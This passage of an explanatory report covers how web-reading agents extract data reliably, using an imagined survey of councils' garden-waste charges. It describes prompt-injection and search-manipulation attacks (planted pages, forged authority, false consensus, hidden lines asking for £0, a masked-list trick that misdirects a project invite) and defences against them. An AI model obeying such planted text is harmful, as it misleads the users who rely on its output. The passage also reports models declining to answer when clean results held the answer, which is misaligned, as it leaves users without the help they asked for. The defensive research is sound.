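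Newer models may resist false articles better. These articles were also unusually persuasive because each was written for a specific question. An outdated council page is less elaborate, but its official source may also make it persuasive.

### SearchGEO

Chen, Ren and colleagues tested newer models with a framework called SearchGEO. They wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a brand for an imaginary attacker to promote in each. To simulate the attacks, they replaced one or three of the ten search results with planted pages. They tested 13 models on every request, once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of manipulation. Further experiments brought the total to more than 6,000 cases.

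The percentages below are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the agent recommended the promoted brand.

| Manipulation | Planted content | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A command in text that people can't see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claim | A false statement in the same hidden places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
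| Forged authority | One page that looks institutional | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| False consensus | Three different kinds of page that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An "official" page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The models largely resisted hidden instructions but were much more vulnerable to ordinary-looking evidence. Overall rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The number of searches did not explain the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro made about twice as many searches as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had a rate of 9.1%.

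In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, the false-consensus attack succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same page or changing its position in the results made little difference. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), which tested agents that write long reports, also found that rank had little influence, but found no consistent increase from adding documents. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so the collapse they observed may be due more to how directly the false article answered the question than to its rank.

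Chen, Ren and colleagues tried two changes to the agent on three of the models: a prompt to scrutinise and compare sources, and the standard set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

| Model | No defence | Warning prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models but left a substantial risk. OpenClaw raised Gemini's rate for forged authority by 31.8 percentage points, so a defence tested on one model may not work on another.

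A model with a low attack success rate can still fail to give useful answers when the search results are clean. In ten further scenarios, the agent had to recommend an add-on for OpenClaw. When three fake pages promoted an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it all ten times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. With clean results, though, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios, while GPT-5.4-mini gave one every time. In the garden-waste survey, a model that withholds answers this often might leave many true charges out of the table.

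SearchGEO guarantees that the agent receives a planted page, so its rates don't estimate how often this happens on the live web. It also tests recommendations, where an unfamiliar brand can make a model more cautious. A model that receives one page and a question about a price on it has much less reason for caution.

### When agreement is evidence

It is sensible to trust a claim more when three sources make it, provided that they found it out separately. Suppose each source is wrong with probability *ε* = 0.05, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of the three are wrong is

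3*ε*²(1 − *ε*) + *ε*³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. A majority vote therefore fails about a seventh as often as a single source, or even less often if the wrong sources give different wrong values.

If all three sources copy one page, they are right or wrong together, and the error rate stays at 5%. It also stays at 5% if only two share an origin, because those two always outvote the third. The third source can still reveal a disagreement, which is a reason to record all the values and not only the majority value.

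Sources can show the same wrong price without copying each other. The most likely wrong value is last year's price, so several pages that haven't been updated may all show the same old figure, such as £49. Using the same model to read every page is another reason errors can coincide. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) notes that agents with the same underlying model make correlated errors, and it treats such a group as roughly one vote.

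### Detecting copies

Shared mistakes are the best sign that one table of facts was copied from another. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava reason that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources will often agree on the truth but will rarely make the same mistake.

Let *n* be the number of equally likely false values, and let *c* be the probability that a copier takes a given value from the other source. Their model gives these probabilities for one fact:

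| Two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − *ε*)² | *c*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ε*)² |
| The same false value | *ε*²/*n* | *cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*²/*n* |

With *ε* = 0.05, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8, two sites are only 1.04 times as likely to share a true value if one copies the other as if they are independent, but about 160 times as likely to share a false one. So if two comparison sites list the same wrong charges for several towns, the charges probably have a common origin. If they are all last year's charges, that origin may be the towns' own old pages.

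In an example from Dong and colleagues, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is entirely correct, while the fourth and fifth copied from the third, with one copying error. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Without the two copiers, the vote gets four right and leaves a three-way tie on the other. Giving more weight to the most accurate source breaks the tie correctly.

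The method depends on which values are false, which is also what it is meant to determine, so it alternates between estimating the true values and estimating who copied whom. This can go wrong when copiers are the majority, because their shared errors look like the truth. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* found that the signal from shared errors weakened in that case. For the survey, the group could start from a few dozen charges it has confirmed with the towns.

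Software can find copied prose by comparing the wording. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared overlapping five-word runs in 200,000 news articles and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample left out many of the near-copies. The method recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that a language model had reworded.

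A second test checked the later article for new names, dates, amounts and quotations. It flagged 91% of the copies reworded by one model and only one of 100 independent reports. However, it flagged 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source, since journalists usually add new details. Neither test would help much with two bare tables of prices.

Metales and colleagues also found that repeating a claim can make models more likely to accept it. The small model phi4 accepted false claims about invented people 21% of the time when it saw one report, and 90% of the time when it saw three identical reports credited to different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose only from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. When a note explained that the reports had one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected the true ones.

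Removing copied reports worked better than explaining the copying to the models. In a simulated stream of news, showing models only one report from each group of detected copies lowered the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. It also lowered the share of truths they accepted, by at most 4.2 points on average. An extraction program can likewise remove detected copies before it compares values.

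### A procedure for conflicts

*Data Fusion* (Dong and Naumann, 2009) lists simple rules that databases use for conflicting values, such as taking the value from a named source, taking the most recent one, holding a vote or passing all the values on. No single rule suits every field. A vote makes sense for a product rating, but it can give the wrong figure for a town's charge, which the town itself sets.

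For the garden-waste survey, the program could apply these rules in order:

1. Discard values for a different town, service or year.
2. Prefer the body that sets the fact. The town's own page outranks a newspaper or comparison site.
3. If that body gives several values, compare the dates on which they take effect. The date of publication is a poor substitute, because a new page may announce next year's charge.
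4. If no value comes from that body, group the pages by origin and count each group once.
5. If the conflict remains, keep every value with its source and date, and mark the field "conflict".
6. If no value has adequate support, record "not established".

Suppose the group wants the charge for 2026/27. A town's service page lists £52 from April 2026, two comparison sites list £49 without a date, and a newspaper reports a proposed £58 for the following year. The first rule removes the £58 and the second selects the £52. If the town's own list of fees shows £55 from the same April, the third rule doesn't settle which amount is correct, and the record should show both until somebody asks the town.

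The builder should write these rules into the plan before the program reads any page, and ordinary code should apply them. If a model decides which source looks more authoritative, a page can influence the decision by its appearance, as the forged pages in SearchGEO did. A false date can still defeat the third rule, but only on a page that has passed the second.

If a page mentions no charge, the program can label the charge "not stated" for that page. It should use "not established" only when it has checked all its sources and found no adequate answer. The rules should determine the label, not a model's general uncertainty. In one Synthetic Web run, o1 replied that the data was incomplete even though several articles contained the answer.

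## Measuring how often page content leads to wrong output

The consumer group can't tell from its finished table how many of the 10,000 values are wrong, because a false charge of £40 looks just like a true one. Somebody has to compare a sample of the values with their pages. A sensible order of work is:

1. Define each field and the outcomes to count.
2. Draw a random sample of pages that nobody used to write or tune the agent.
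3. Record the right answers for those pages.
4. Compare the agent's values with the right answers and calculate an error rate, with an interval.
5. Edit some pages and rerun the agent to see what its values depend on.
6. Plant hostile text in other pages and count the values that change.

### Five outcomes for each value

The unit to score is one field on one page, such as the annual charge on one town's page. It has five possible outcomes:

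| Outcome | On the page | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | £52 | £52 |
| Wrong | £52 | £40 |
| Missed | £52 | "not stated" |
| Invented | No charge | £40 |
| Correctly blank | No charge | "not stated" |

Blank outputs need to be sorted by type before they are scored. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026), which concerns company sustainability reports, lists several types, including system errors, a literal "n/a" and refusals written out as sentences. Suppose the agent fails to fetch a page that gives no charge for a second bin. The empty field would be scored as correct even though the agent never read the page, so failures like this need to be counted separately.

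Studies also use "hallucination" for different outcomes. Kim and colleagues apply it to pages with at least one empty record. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) defines one hallucination rate as the share of generated values that appear in neither of two databases, so the two rates are not comparable.

### How a high F1 can hide invented values

Precision is the share of returned values that are correct. Recall is the share of values stated on the pages that the agent returned correctly. If *C*, *W*, *I* and *M* are the numbers of correct, wrong, invented and missed values, then

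precision = *C*/(*C* + *W* + *I*)

recall = *C*/(*C* + *W* + *M*)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Correctly blank fields do not appear in any of the formulas.

The invented figures below are for 200 pages, of which only 20 state a charge for a second bin.

| | Four common fields | Second-bin charge | All five fields |
|---|---|---|---|
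| Correct | 760 | 18 | 778 |
| Wrong | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Invented | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| Missed | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Correctly blank | 8 | 153 | 161 |
| Precision | 97.4% | 39.1% | 94.2% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| F1 | 96.9% | 54.5% | 95.2% |

In the results, 28 of the 46 second-bin charges are false, and 27 of those belong to towns whose pages give no such charge. These errors have little effect on the overall F1 of 95% because the field is rare and contributes so few values.

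In *From archive to resource*, Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026) extracted 44 fields from 205 of Bayer's old animal-study reports, with an average F1 of 95.6%. But precision was only 32.5% for the method of anaesthesia, which many reports don't mention, so about two in three of the values returned for that field were wrong or invented.

Scoring conventions can raise the figures further. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues counted partial matches, such as "Oral" for "Oral Gavage", as correct. They also counted a wrong value against precision but not recall, which would raise the overall recall in the table from 96.3% to 98.4%.

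Another benchmark called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to Ferguson and Pennington's, gives credit for correct blanks. By that rule the second-bin field would score about 86%, because the agent correctly left 153 of the 200 fields blank. That score is a fair measure of how often the agent handles a page correctly, but a poor guide to whether a charge in the table is real. Publishing the five counts for each field lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

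### Right answers for fidelity and for truth

Checking fidelity (whether the output matches the page) and truth (whether it matches the facts) requires separate reference answers. For fidelity, a person records what the stored page states. They should work from a screenshot or the page rendered in a browser, because the converted text may already have lost details such as a charge. Comparing extracted values with the converted text tests only the model that reads it and misses errors made during conversion.

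To find the true values, the group needs an independent source, such as a phone call to the town. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes a method that needs fewer checks, consulting a second database only when a value fails to match the first. In the survey, that would mean phoning only the towns where the agent's value differs from the page. This would miss an outdated £52 that the agent had copied correctly. The group should therefore phone a random selection of towns, including those where the value matches the page.

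Suppose 5% of the extracted charges don't match their pages, and 6% of the pages are out of date. If the two problems are unrelated, about 1 − 0.95 × 0.94 = 10.7% of the charges in the table are wrong, apart from a few that are correct by chance. A model that reads pages more accurately could remove only about half of those errors.

The correct answer can also change before anyone checks the agent's output. If a town raises its charge from £49 to £52 on 1 April, an agent that fetched the page on 31 March was right to return £49. The reference scripts in WebLists and the stable facts in LiveWeb-IE both address this. However, a reference script can break when a site changes its layout, and the test then counts the error against the agent. Stable facts exclude most prices, so a test built on them can't show whether an agent confuses this year's price with last year's.

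Measuring fidelity against stored copies avoids both problems, but it can't show how the agent handles newer pages. The group could keep one fixed set of stored pages for comparing versions of its agent and add a fresh random sample each time it repeats the survey. For some of the fresh pages, a person should open the live page in an ordinary browser on the day the agent fetches it, in case the site sent the agent something different. Anyone phoning a town should ask what the charge was on the date of the fetch.

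*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports substantial errors in the reference answers of every public structured-output benchmark it reviewed. Many apparent model errors turned out to be mistakes in those reference answers.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues caught ambiguous fields by running several extraction systems from different model families on each real document and examining where they disagreed. If more than one answer was defensible, they rewrote the field's definition and ran the systems again. If only one was, a reviewer settled the disagreement. For example, if two systems returned £30 and £37.25 for a second bin on Braintree's page, the group would learn that its definition was too vague. Values on which every system agreed went into the answer key, so the key could include errors that every system made. Someone should check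 a sample of those values by hand.

### Matching rules, human markers and model judges

Software can compare most of the survey's values with the right answers once both are in the same form, for example with charges in whole pence, dates in one format and phone numbers without spaces. Without this step, exact matching can reject correct values that are written differently. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that the official rules of several web-agent benchmarks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. One rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park".

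Loose rules have the opposite effect. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested three models with web search on the reference details of 931 scientific papers. The models got the authors right 90.7% of the time if only the first author's surname had to match, and 79.6% if every surname did. Some rules for names accept a match when one string contains the other. Applied to amounts, such a rule would accept "£5" for "£52". Ferguson and Pennington avoid this by setting a rule for each field, such as an exact match for identifiers, a 0.1% margin for amounts and a comparison of meaning for free text.

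People are better at judging unusual cases, but they don't always agree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a phone agent had completed its task. Reading a charge off a page is easier, but two people should still mark some of the same pages independently and then settle their differences.

Marking by hand is slow but practical for a sample. An expert at Bayer took about 25 minutes to find all 44 fields in a report, or 34 seconds per field. At that pace, 400 garden-waste values would take less than four hours.

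The alternative is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *AgentRewardBench* tested several judges on web agents' runs, and none had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) traces many such errors to judges accepting invented content in an agent's final answer. A judge of extracted values therefore needs the page as well as the answer.

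More recent automated judges still make mistakes, some by being too lenient and others by being too strict. In *iOSWorld* (2026), one of two automated judges gave phone agents an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was too strict about answers to legal questions. It agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. As a result, it marked 62.1% of the answers correct, compared with 72.0% for people.

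Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors distort a score. Let *θ* be the true share of correct answers, *q*₁ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and *q*₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. On average, the judge accepts a share

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the share of answers the judge accepts, *p*, is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87%, so the agent's error rate looks like 13% instead of 5%. If the agent is right only 60% of the time, the same judge accepts 66% of its answers, which overstates its accuracy. Judge errors like these make the difference between good and bad agents look smaller than it is.

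If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are known, the equation can be solved for the true share:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.87 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 95%. But *q*₀ and *q*₁ have to be estimated from answers that people have marked, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error in them.

Suppose people mark 400 independent values for the survey and find 20 wrong. Their marks alone give an error rate of 5%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Using those marks to correct the judge in the example gives a standard error of about 2.6 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even if the judge marks unlimited further values. For an accurate agent and a judge this weak, it is better to use the human marks directly.

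Reusing *q*₀ and *q*₁ for another model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. With one judge, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 was 0.09 for one model's biology answers and 0.38 for the other's. Reusing one model's figures for both can make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. To compare two reading models, the group needs hand-marked answers from each.

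A judge has to read the page to check a value, so text planted there can influence the judge too.

Rao and Callison-Burch used their judge for much less. Rules settled 93.6% of the fields, and the judge only sorted the remaining errors into types, such as invented values and values from a different paper. A person agreed with the judge on 80.4% of a sample of these hard cases, but the disagreements could not affect the overall accuracy figure. A judge in the survey could likewise sort errors that people or rules have already found.

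### An audit of 80 pages

Suppose the group draws 80 of its 2,000 towns at random and checks all five fields for each. It finds 20 wrong values among the 400, counting every kind of error. The sample error rate is 5%, but another sample of 80 towns would give a slightly different figure, so the group also needs a confidence interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, on simulated results. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples were worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* in *n* checks, the 95% Wilson interval is

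[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)]/(1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, it runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%.

This still assumes that the 400 checks are independent, which is doubtful because five of them come from each page. If the agent received an old copy of a page, several fields may be wrong at once. Errors clustered strongly in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, where models got 83.6% of fields right, with about eight scored fields per paper. If the errors had been independent, roughly 23% of entries would have been entirely correct, but 50.9% were. The errors clustered partly because the models sometimes described the wrong paper and partly because recent papers were harder.

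The design effect measures how much information clustering removes. For *m* values per page with a correlation of *ρ* between them, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If *ρ* is 0, the values are independent and the design effect is 1. If *ρ* is 1, all five values on a page are right or wrong together, so checking all five gives the group no more information than checking one. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 400 checks then give about as much information as 400/3 ≈ 133 independent ones, and the Wilson interval widens to about 2.4–10.1%, or between 240 and 1,010 wrong values across the whole survey.

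The group can estimate the correlation from its own audit. If the 20 errors are on 20 different pages, the correlation is close to zero and a quarter of the records contain an error. If they account for every field on four pages, the correlation is 1 and only 5% of the records contain an error. Checking more pages narrows the interval more than checking extra fields on the same pages.

Errors can cluster across pages too. If 300 towns share a website supplier, about 12 of them will be in the sample, and one faulty extraction rule could get all 12 wrong. The group should report the error rate for these towns separately.

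A general audit also gives little information about rare fields. If one page in ten states a second-bin charge, the sample will contain only about eight such pages. The group can check an extra random sample of the records in which the agent returned a second-bin charge, since any invented charges will be among those. It should exclude these extra checks from the overall error rate because they would distort it.

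The sample should exclude pages used to improve the agent. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues refined their prompts on the same 205 reports they scored. On 39 new reports, average precision over 28 of the fields fell from 97.9% to 95.1%. They think the new reports may have contained more gaps, which could explain the drop, but only the new reports show how the prompts work on unfamiliar material.

### Testing with edited pages

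An audit finds wrong values but doesn't show what the correct ones depend on. An agent might return £52 because it read the right line, because £52 also appears in a news item, or because the model remembers an old copy of the page. A paired page-edit test can help separate these cases. The group takes stored pages that the agent read correctly and runs the agent on three further versions of each:

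- one with the stated charge changed, for example from £52 to £57
- one with something irrelevant changed, such as the headline of a news item
- one with no change at all

The new charge should be plausible. It should replace the old one everywhere on the page, including in any machine-readable data, because a page that shows both charges has no single right answer. The edit should be made in the stored HTML so that the test covers conversion of the HTML as well as reading.

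Suppose the group does this with 200 pages and gets these (invented) results:

| Version | Desired result | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Charge changed | The output follows the new charge | 188 (94%) |
| Irrelevant text changed | The output stays the same | 186 (93%); 14 changed |
| Nothing changed | The output stays the same | 196 (98%); 4 changed |

In the plain rerun, four outputs (2%) changed although the page did not, which gives the noise level. After the irrelevant edit, 14 outputs changed (middle row), about 10 more than noise would explain, or 5% of pages. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap. A paired significance test gives a probability of at most about 3% for a gap this large, however the two groups of pages overlap. On those 10 or so pages, the agent seems sensitive to text that should not matter.

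On 12 pages (6%), the output did not match the new charge. A few of these may be noise too, and the others need individual inspection. If the agent still returned £52, the model may have relied on memory, or the editor may have missed a copy of the old price. If it returned £37, it may have picked up the charge for a replacement bin. If it returned "not stated", the edit may have broken the layout that the converter relied on.

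Following an edit shows that the output depends on the stated fact, which is evidence of fidelity but not of truth.

Verma and Yadav tested hidden instructions by comparing each model's summaries of clean and altered versions of the same pages, but they did not report rerunning the models on the clean pages. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity in meaning was 0.698 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.695 for Gemma 9B, although manual checks found that the instructions had affected almost twice as many of Llama's summaries as Gemma's. Most of the difference between the paired summaries was therefore probably ordinary variation in wording. Fields such as prices are easier to compare, but a rerun is still necessary.

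### What an attack success rate measures

The same method works for planted text. The tester adds a hostile line to a page and compares the agent's output with its output on the clean version. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted, so its meaning depends on how the tester defines that result.

Many security tests, including Baya's, count only hijacked actions. An agent that extracts garden-waste charges could show a 0% hijack rate on such a test and still return £0 for every town whose page contains a planted line, so its test has to count changed values.

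The attack success rate counts only the errors the attacker wanted, so it can understate the damage. Suppose a tester takes 100 pages that the agent reads correctly and adds a line to each asking it to report the charge as £0. Three records come back as £0 and five as "not stated". The attack success rate is 3%, but the agent has lost 8% of the charges. If the converter removed 40 of the added lines, the success rate among the 60 that reached the model is 5%. The 3% rate describes the whole agent with this converter, but the 5% rate is a better guide if the builder plans to change converters.

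A result of zero needs an interval as well. The usual formula gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, which would mean that failure is impossible. A better upper limit is the highest rate *r* at which *n* independent attempts would still all fail 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit for the success rate (95% confidence) |
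|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 84 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Baya's test had 84 attack cases, so judging by the results alone, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. The fixed program gives further reason for confidence that actions won't be hijacked, but it does not protect the returned values, so the number of attack cases matters much more for those values.

The attempts also have to vary in wording. Planting one sentence on 300 pages tests it across many layouts, but that is close to a single test of the wording. Testing thirty wordings on ten pages each would reveal more about the model.

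The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. If the program rejects charges of £0, the attacker can use £35 instead, and if it deletes hidden text, the attacker can put the false charge in a visible footnote. An attacker who knows which model the agent uses can also try many wordings in private and publish only one that works. If each wording had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 tries would produce at least one success 63% of the time.

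A fixed list of attacks is likely to understate what a determined attacker could achieve. In a better test, a tester gets the agent's code and prompts, practice pages and a limited number of tries, then scores their best attack on pages they haven't seen. The report should state how many tries the tester had, because a 2% attack success rate after 1,000 tries may be stronger evidence of a good defence than 0% against ten old attacks.

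## Checks that limit or catch wrong values

A builder can check the reading model's values in several ways before adding them to the results, but no single check catches every kind of error. The table below lists eight hypothetical errors from the garden-waste survey. The range check accepts annual charges from £10 to £200. The quote check requires a passage from the page's visible text that contains the value. The last column assumes that a second model reads a screenshot of the page correctly.

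| Error | Range | Quote | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monthly £4.50 stored as the annual charge | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| £0 from a hidden line | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| £35 from a hidden line | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| £45 from the model's memory | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| £37 for a replacement bin stored as the annual charge | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Tuesday only, when the page also lists Thursday | Missed | Missed | Caught |
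| £35 from a false but visible note | Missed | Missed | Uncertain |
| £52 from an outdated page, when the true charge is £58 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Typed answers and plausible ranges

The easiest check to run is whether an answer has the form the schema requires. This removes refusals, stray sentences and most of the nonsense caused by planted instructions, but a false value of £0 still passes because it is a valid number.

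A range check would catch that £0 and the monthly £4.50. It would also catch a correct £0 from a town that collects for free, so the program should flag unusual values rather than delete them. The check would miss a planted £35 because that value is within the accepted range.

Code can also compare fields with each other. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models read the settings for an engineering calculation from Chinese test records. The software rejects a number without a unit and never fills in a default. It also checks relationships between values, such as whether a response limit is between 1 and 20 times the highest input level. The garden-waste program could flag a second bin that costs far more than the first, or a start date outside the requested year.

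Checks on permitted values and ranges take almost no computation, but they may reject very little. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) extracted facts such as toxicity and minimum temperature from descriptions of about 410,000 tropical species. Of 10.8 million candidate values, the check on permitted values and ranges rejected 0.09%, while a quote check rejected 9.46%. The model left another 37.47% blank. The prompt had already summarised the permitted values, so the model rarely gave any others, and only 10 of the 39 traits were numbers or ranges.

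### One item per call

A separate call for each item confines a planted instruction to that item. The garden-waste program already gives each page its own call.

Making a separate call for each field would add little protection, because all five calls would contain the same page and the same planted line. It would also increase the survey from 2,000 calls to 10,000. Isolation is more useful when one page contains text by several people, such as residents' comments below the town's prices. The program can then leave the comments out of the call that reads the prices. It has to divide the page carefully, because a block that contains only "£40" is useless without the heading "Second bin".

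### Untrusted Content Masking

Nikolić and colleagues built typed answers and isolated calls into Untrusted Content Masking, a defence for step-by-step agents. Someone, ideally the site's owner, must mark every page element that contains text the owner can't vouch for, such as a review or a username. A script replaces each marked element with a placeholder like `id: merchant-name:3` before the page reaches the main model. The model still receives the layout, the menus and the owner's own text.

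To find out what a placeholder hides, the main model specifies the element, a question and the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list. Numbers need a minimum and a maximum, and a list can have at most ten options. A reading model then receives only that element and the question. It writes a few sentences of reasoning and an answer, but the software passes on only the answer, and only if it fits the type. The main model can send at most five questions about each element per task, which makes it hard to extract hidden text letter by letter.

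Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on 100 custom tasks, ten on each of ten websites they had built. Half of the tasks required information from masked text. Three agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. With masking, the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost without it. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, probably because the agent had less clutter to look at.

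The agents also attempted 41 task templates on GitLab, a real code-hosting application. They solved most but declared four unsolvable because those needed free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. When the reading model could return text that a user had approved, the agents did as well as they had without masking.

The security test used WASP attacks that Nikolić and colleagues had strengthened because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. As in Baya's test, an attack counted as successful if it made the agent take an action the attacker wanted, such as deleting a project, not if it caused a wrong answer.

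The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. When one element that contained an attack was wrongly marked as trusted, the attack success rate rose to 6%. Marking a site by hand took 15 to 30 rules, which would be unmanageable for 2,000 sites. Nikolić and colleagues therefore had a model write the rules from a copy of the page with its text removed, so that planted text could not influence the labelling. They compared the types of element the model marked with those that people had marked.

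| Website | Marked by both | Marked only by the model | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

The model missed about 7% of the types people marked on Booking.com and about 11% on GitLab. Each miss could expose the main model to an attacker's text.

Masking does not ensure that a typed answer is correct. Nikolić and colleagues examined what harm an attacker could do on GitLab by controlling these answers. Most of the attacks they found only made the agent less useful, for example by making it repeat an action that had already worked. In one of the two more serious attacks, a user asks the agent to invite someone to the project "dotfiles". The agent goes down the masked list of projects, asks whether each one is "dotfiles", and acts on the first yes. If an attacker's project earlier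 in the list produces a false yes, the agent invites the person to that project instead.

They suggest asking about every candidate at the same time and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. The garden-waste program could do this when choosing among four documents on a town's site. If both an old price list and the current one get a yes, the program should flag the town. Documents that nobody has tampered with can also get two yeses, so someone will have to review some false alarms. For other wrong values, Nikolić and colleagues point to rules on what an agent may do with untrusted data.

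Masking would add little to the survey because the fixed plan already keeps page text away from any model that chooses actions, and the reading model already returns typed answers. If the group trusted the towns' text, masking would leave it visible. Otherwise, masking would hide every charge, and the program would still have to get each one through a typed question.

### Finding the quote on the page

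The plan can require the reading model to return, with each value, a short passage copied word for word from the page. For a charge of £52, the passage might be "First bin £52 a year". Ordinary code then checks that the passage contains the value and appears in the page's visible text.

The quote check rejects a value from the model's memory unless the page happens to contain it. It also rejects a value from hidden text if the code searches only what a visitor can see. An audit of 100 records in Wang's data found that every quote supported its value, which suggests a true rate above 96%, but the audit left out sensitive traits such as toxicity. Wang designed the pipeline to keep only exact matches, yet a later check found that only 90.12% of 5.4 million stored quotes matched. Builders should therefore rerun the quote check on the finished data.

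A matching quote is evidence that a value was extracted faithfully, but not that it is true. Wang's case is extreme because another language model had written the species descriptions, so a quote could match perfectly even if the description was wrong.

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) notes that a verbatim match shows where a passage came from but not whether it supports the extracted fact. For example, "Replacement bin £37" is a genuine quote but the wrong evidence for an annual charge. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes the same problem in company accounts, where a model can attach a real number to an invented measure. The paper's software therefore checks the name of the measure as well as the quote. If the full quote doesn't match, the software can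 accept the number alone, which would be too lenient for the survey because a "52" could come from a phone number.

A model can also judge whether the quote supports the value. In *ODKE+* (2025), software turns each extracted fact into a sentence and asks a model whether the evidence supports it. Only facts that get a yes continue through the pipeline. For the survey, the sentence could be "The annual charge for a first bin in 2026/27 is £52". This check requires another model call for each value, and the judge can make mistakes too.

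Strict matching also rejects some correct values. A model may copy a table row as "First bin £52" when the converted text has a vertical bar between the two cells. To recover such values, Wu and colleagues' software accepts a quote with an ellipsis if every fragment appears in the source in the right order, and it asks the model once more about important fields whose quotes still fail.

Models are better at citing the right page than at identifying the exact words that support a value. On *ExtractBench*, the benchmark for enterprise documents, the best system had an F1 of 84.9% when it had to return a correct value and cite the correct page, but only 46.4% when it had to identify the exact words. A town's page may contain several similar amounts, so a reviewer who has only a link to the page must still work out which one the model used.

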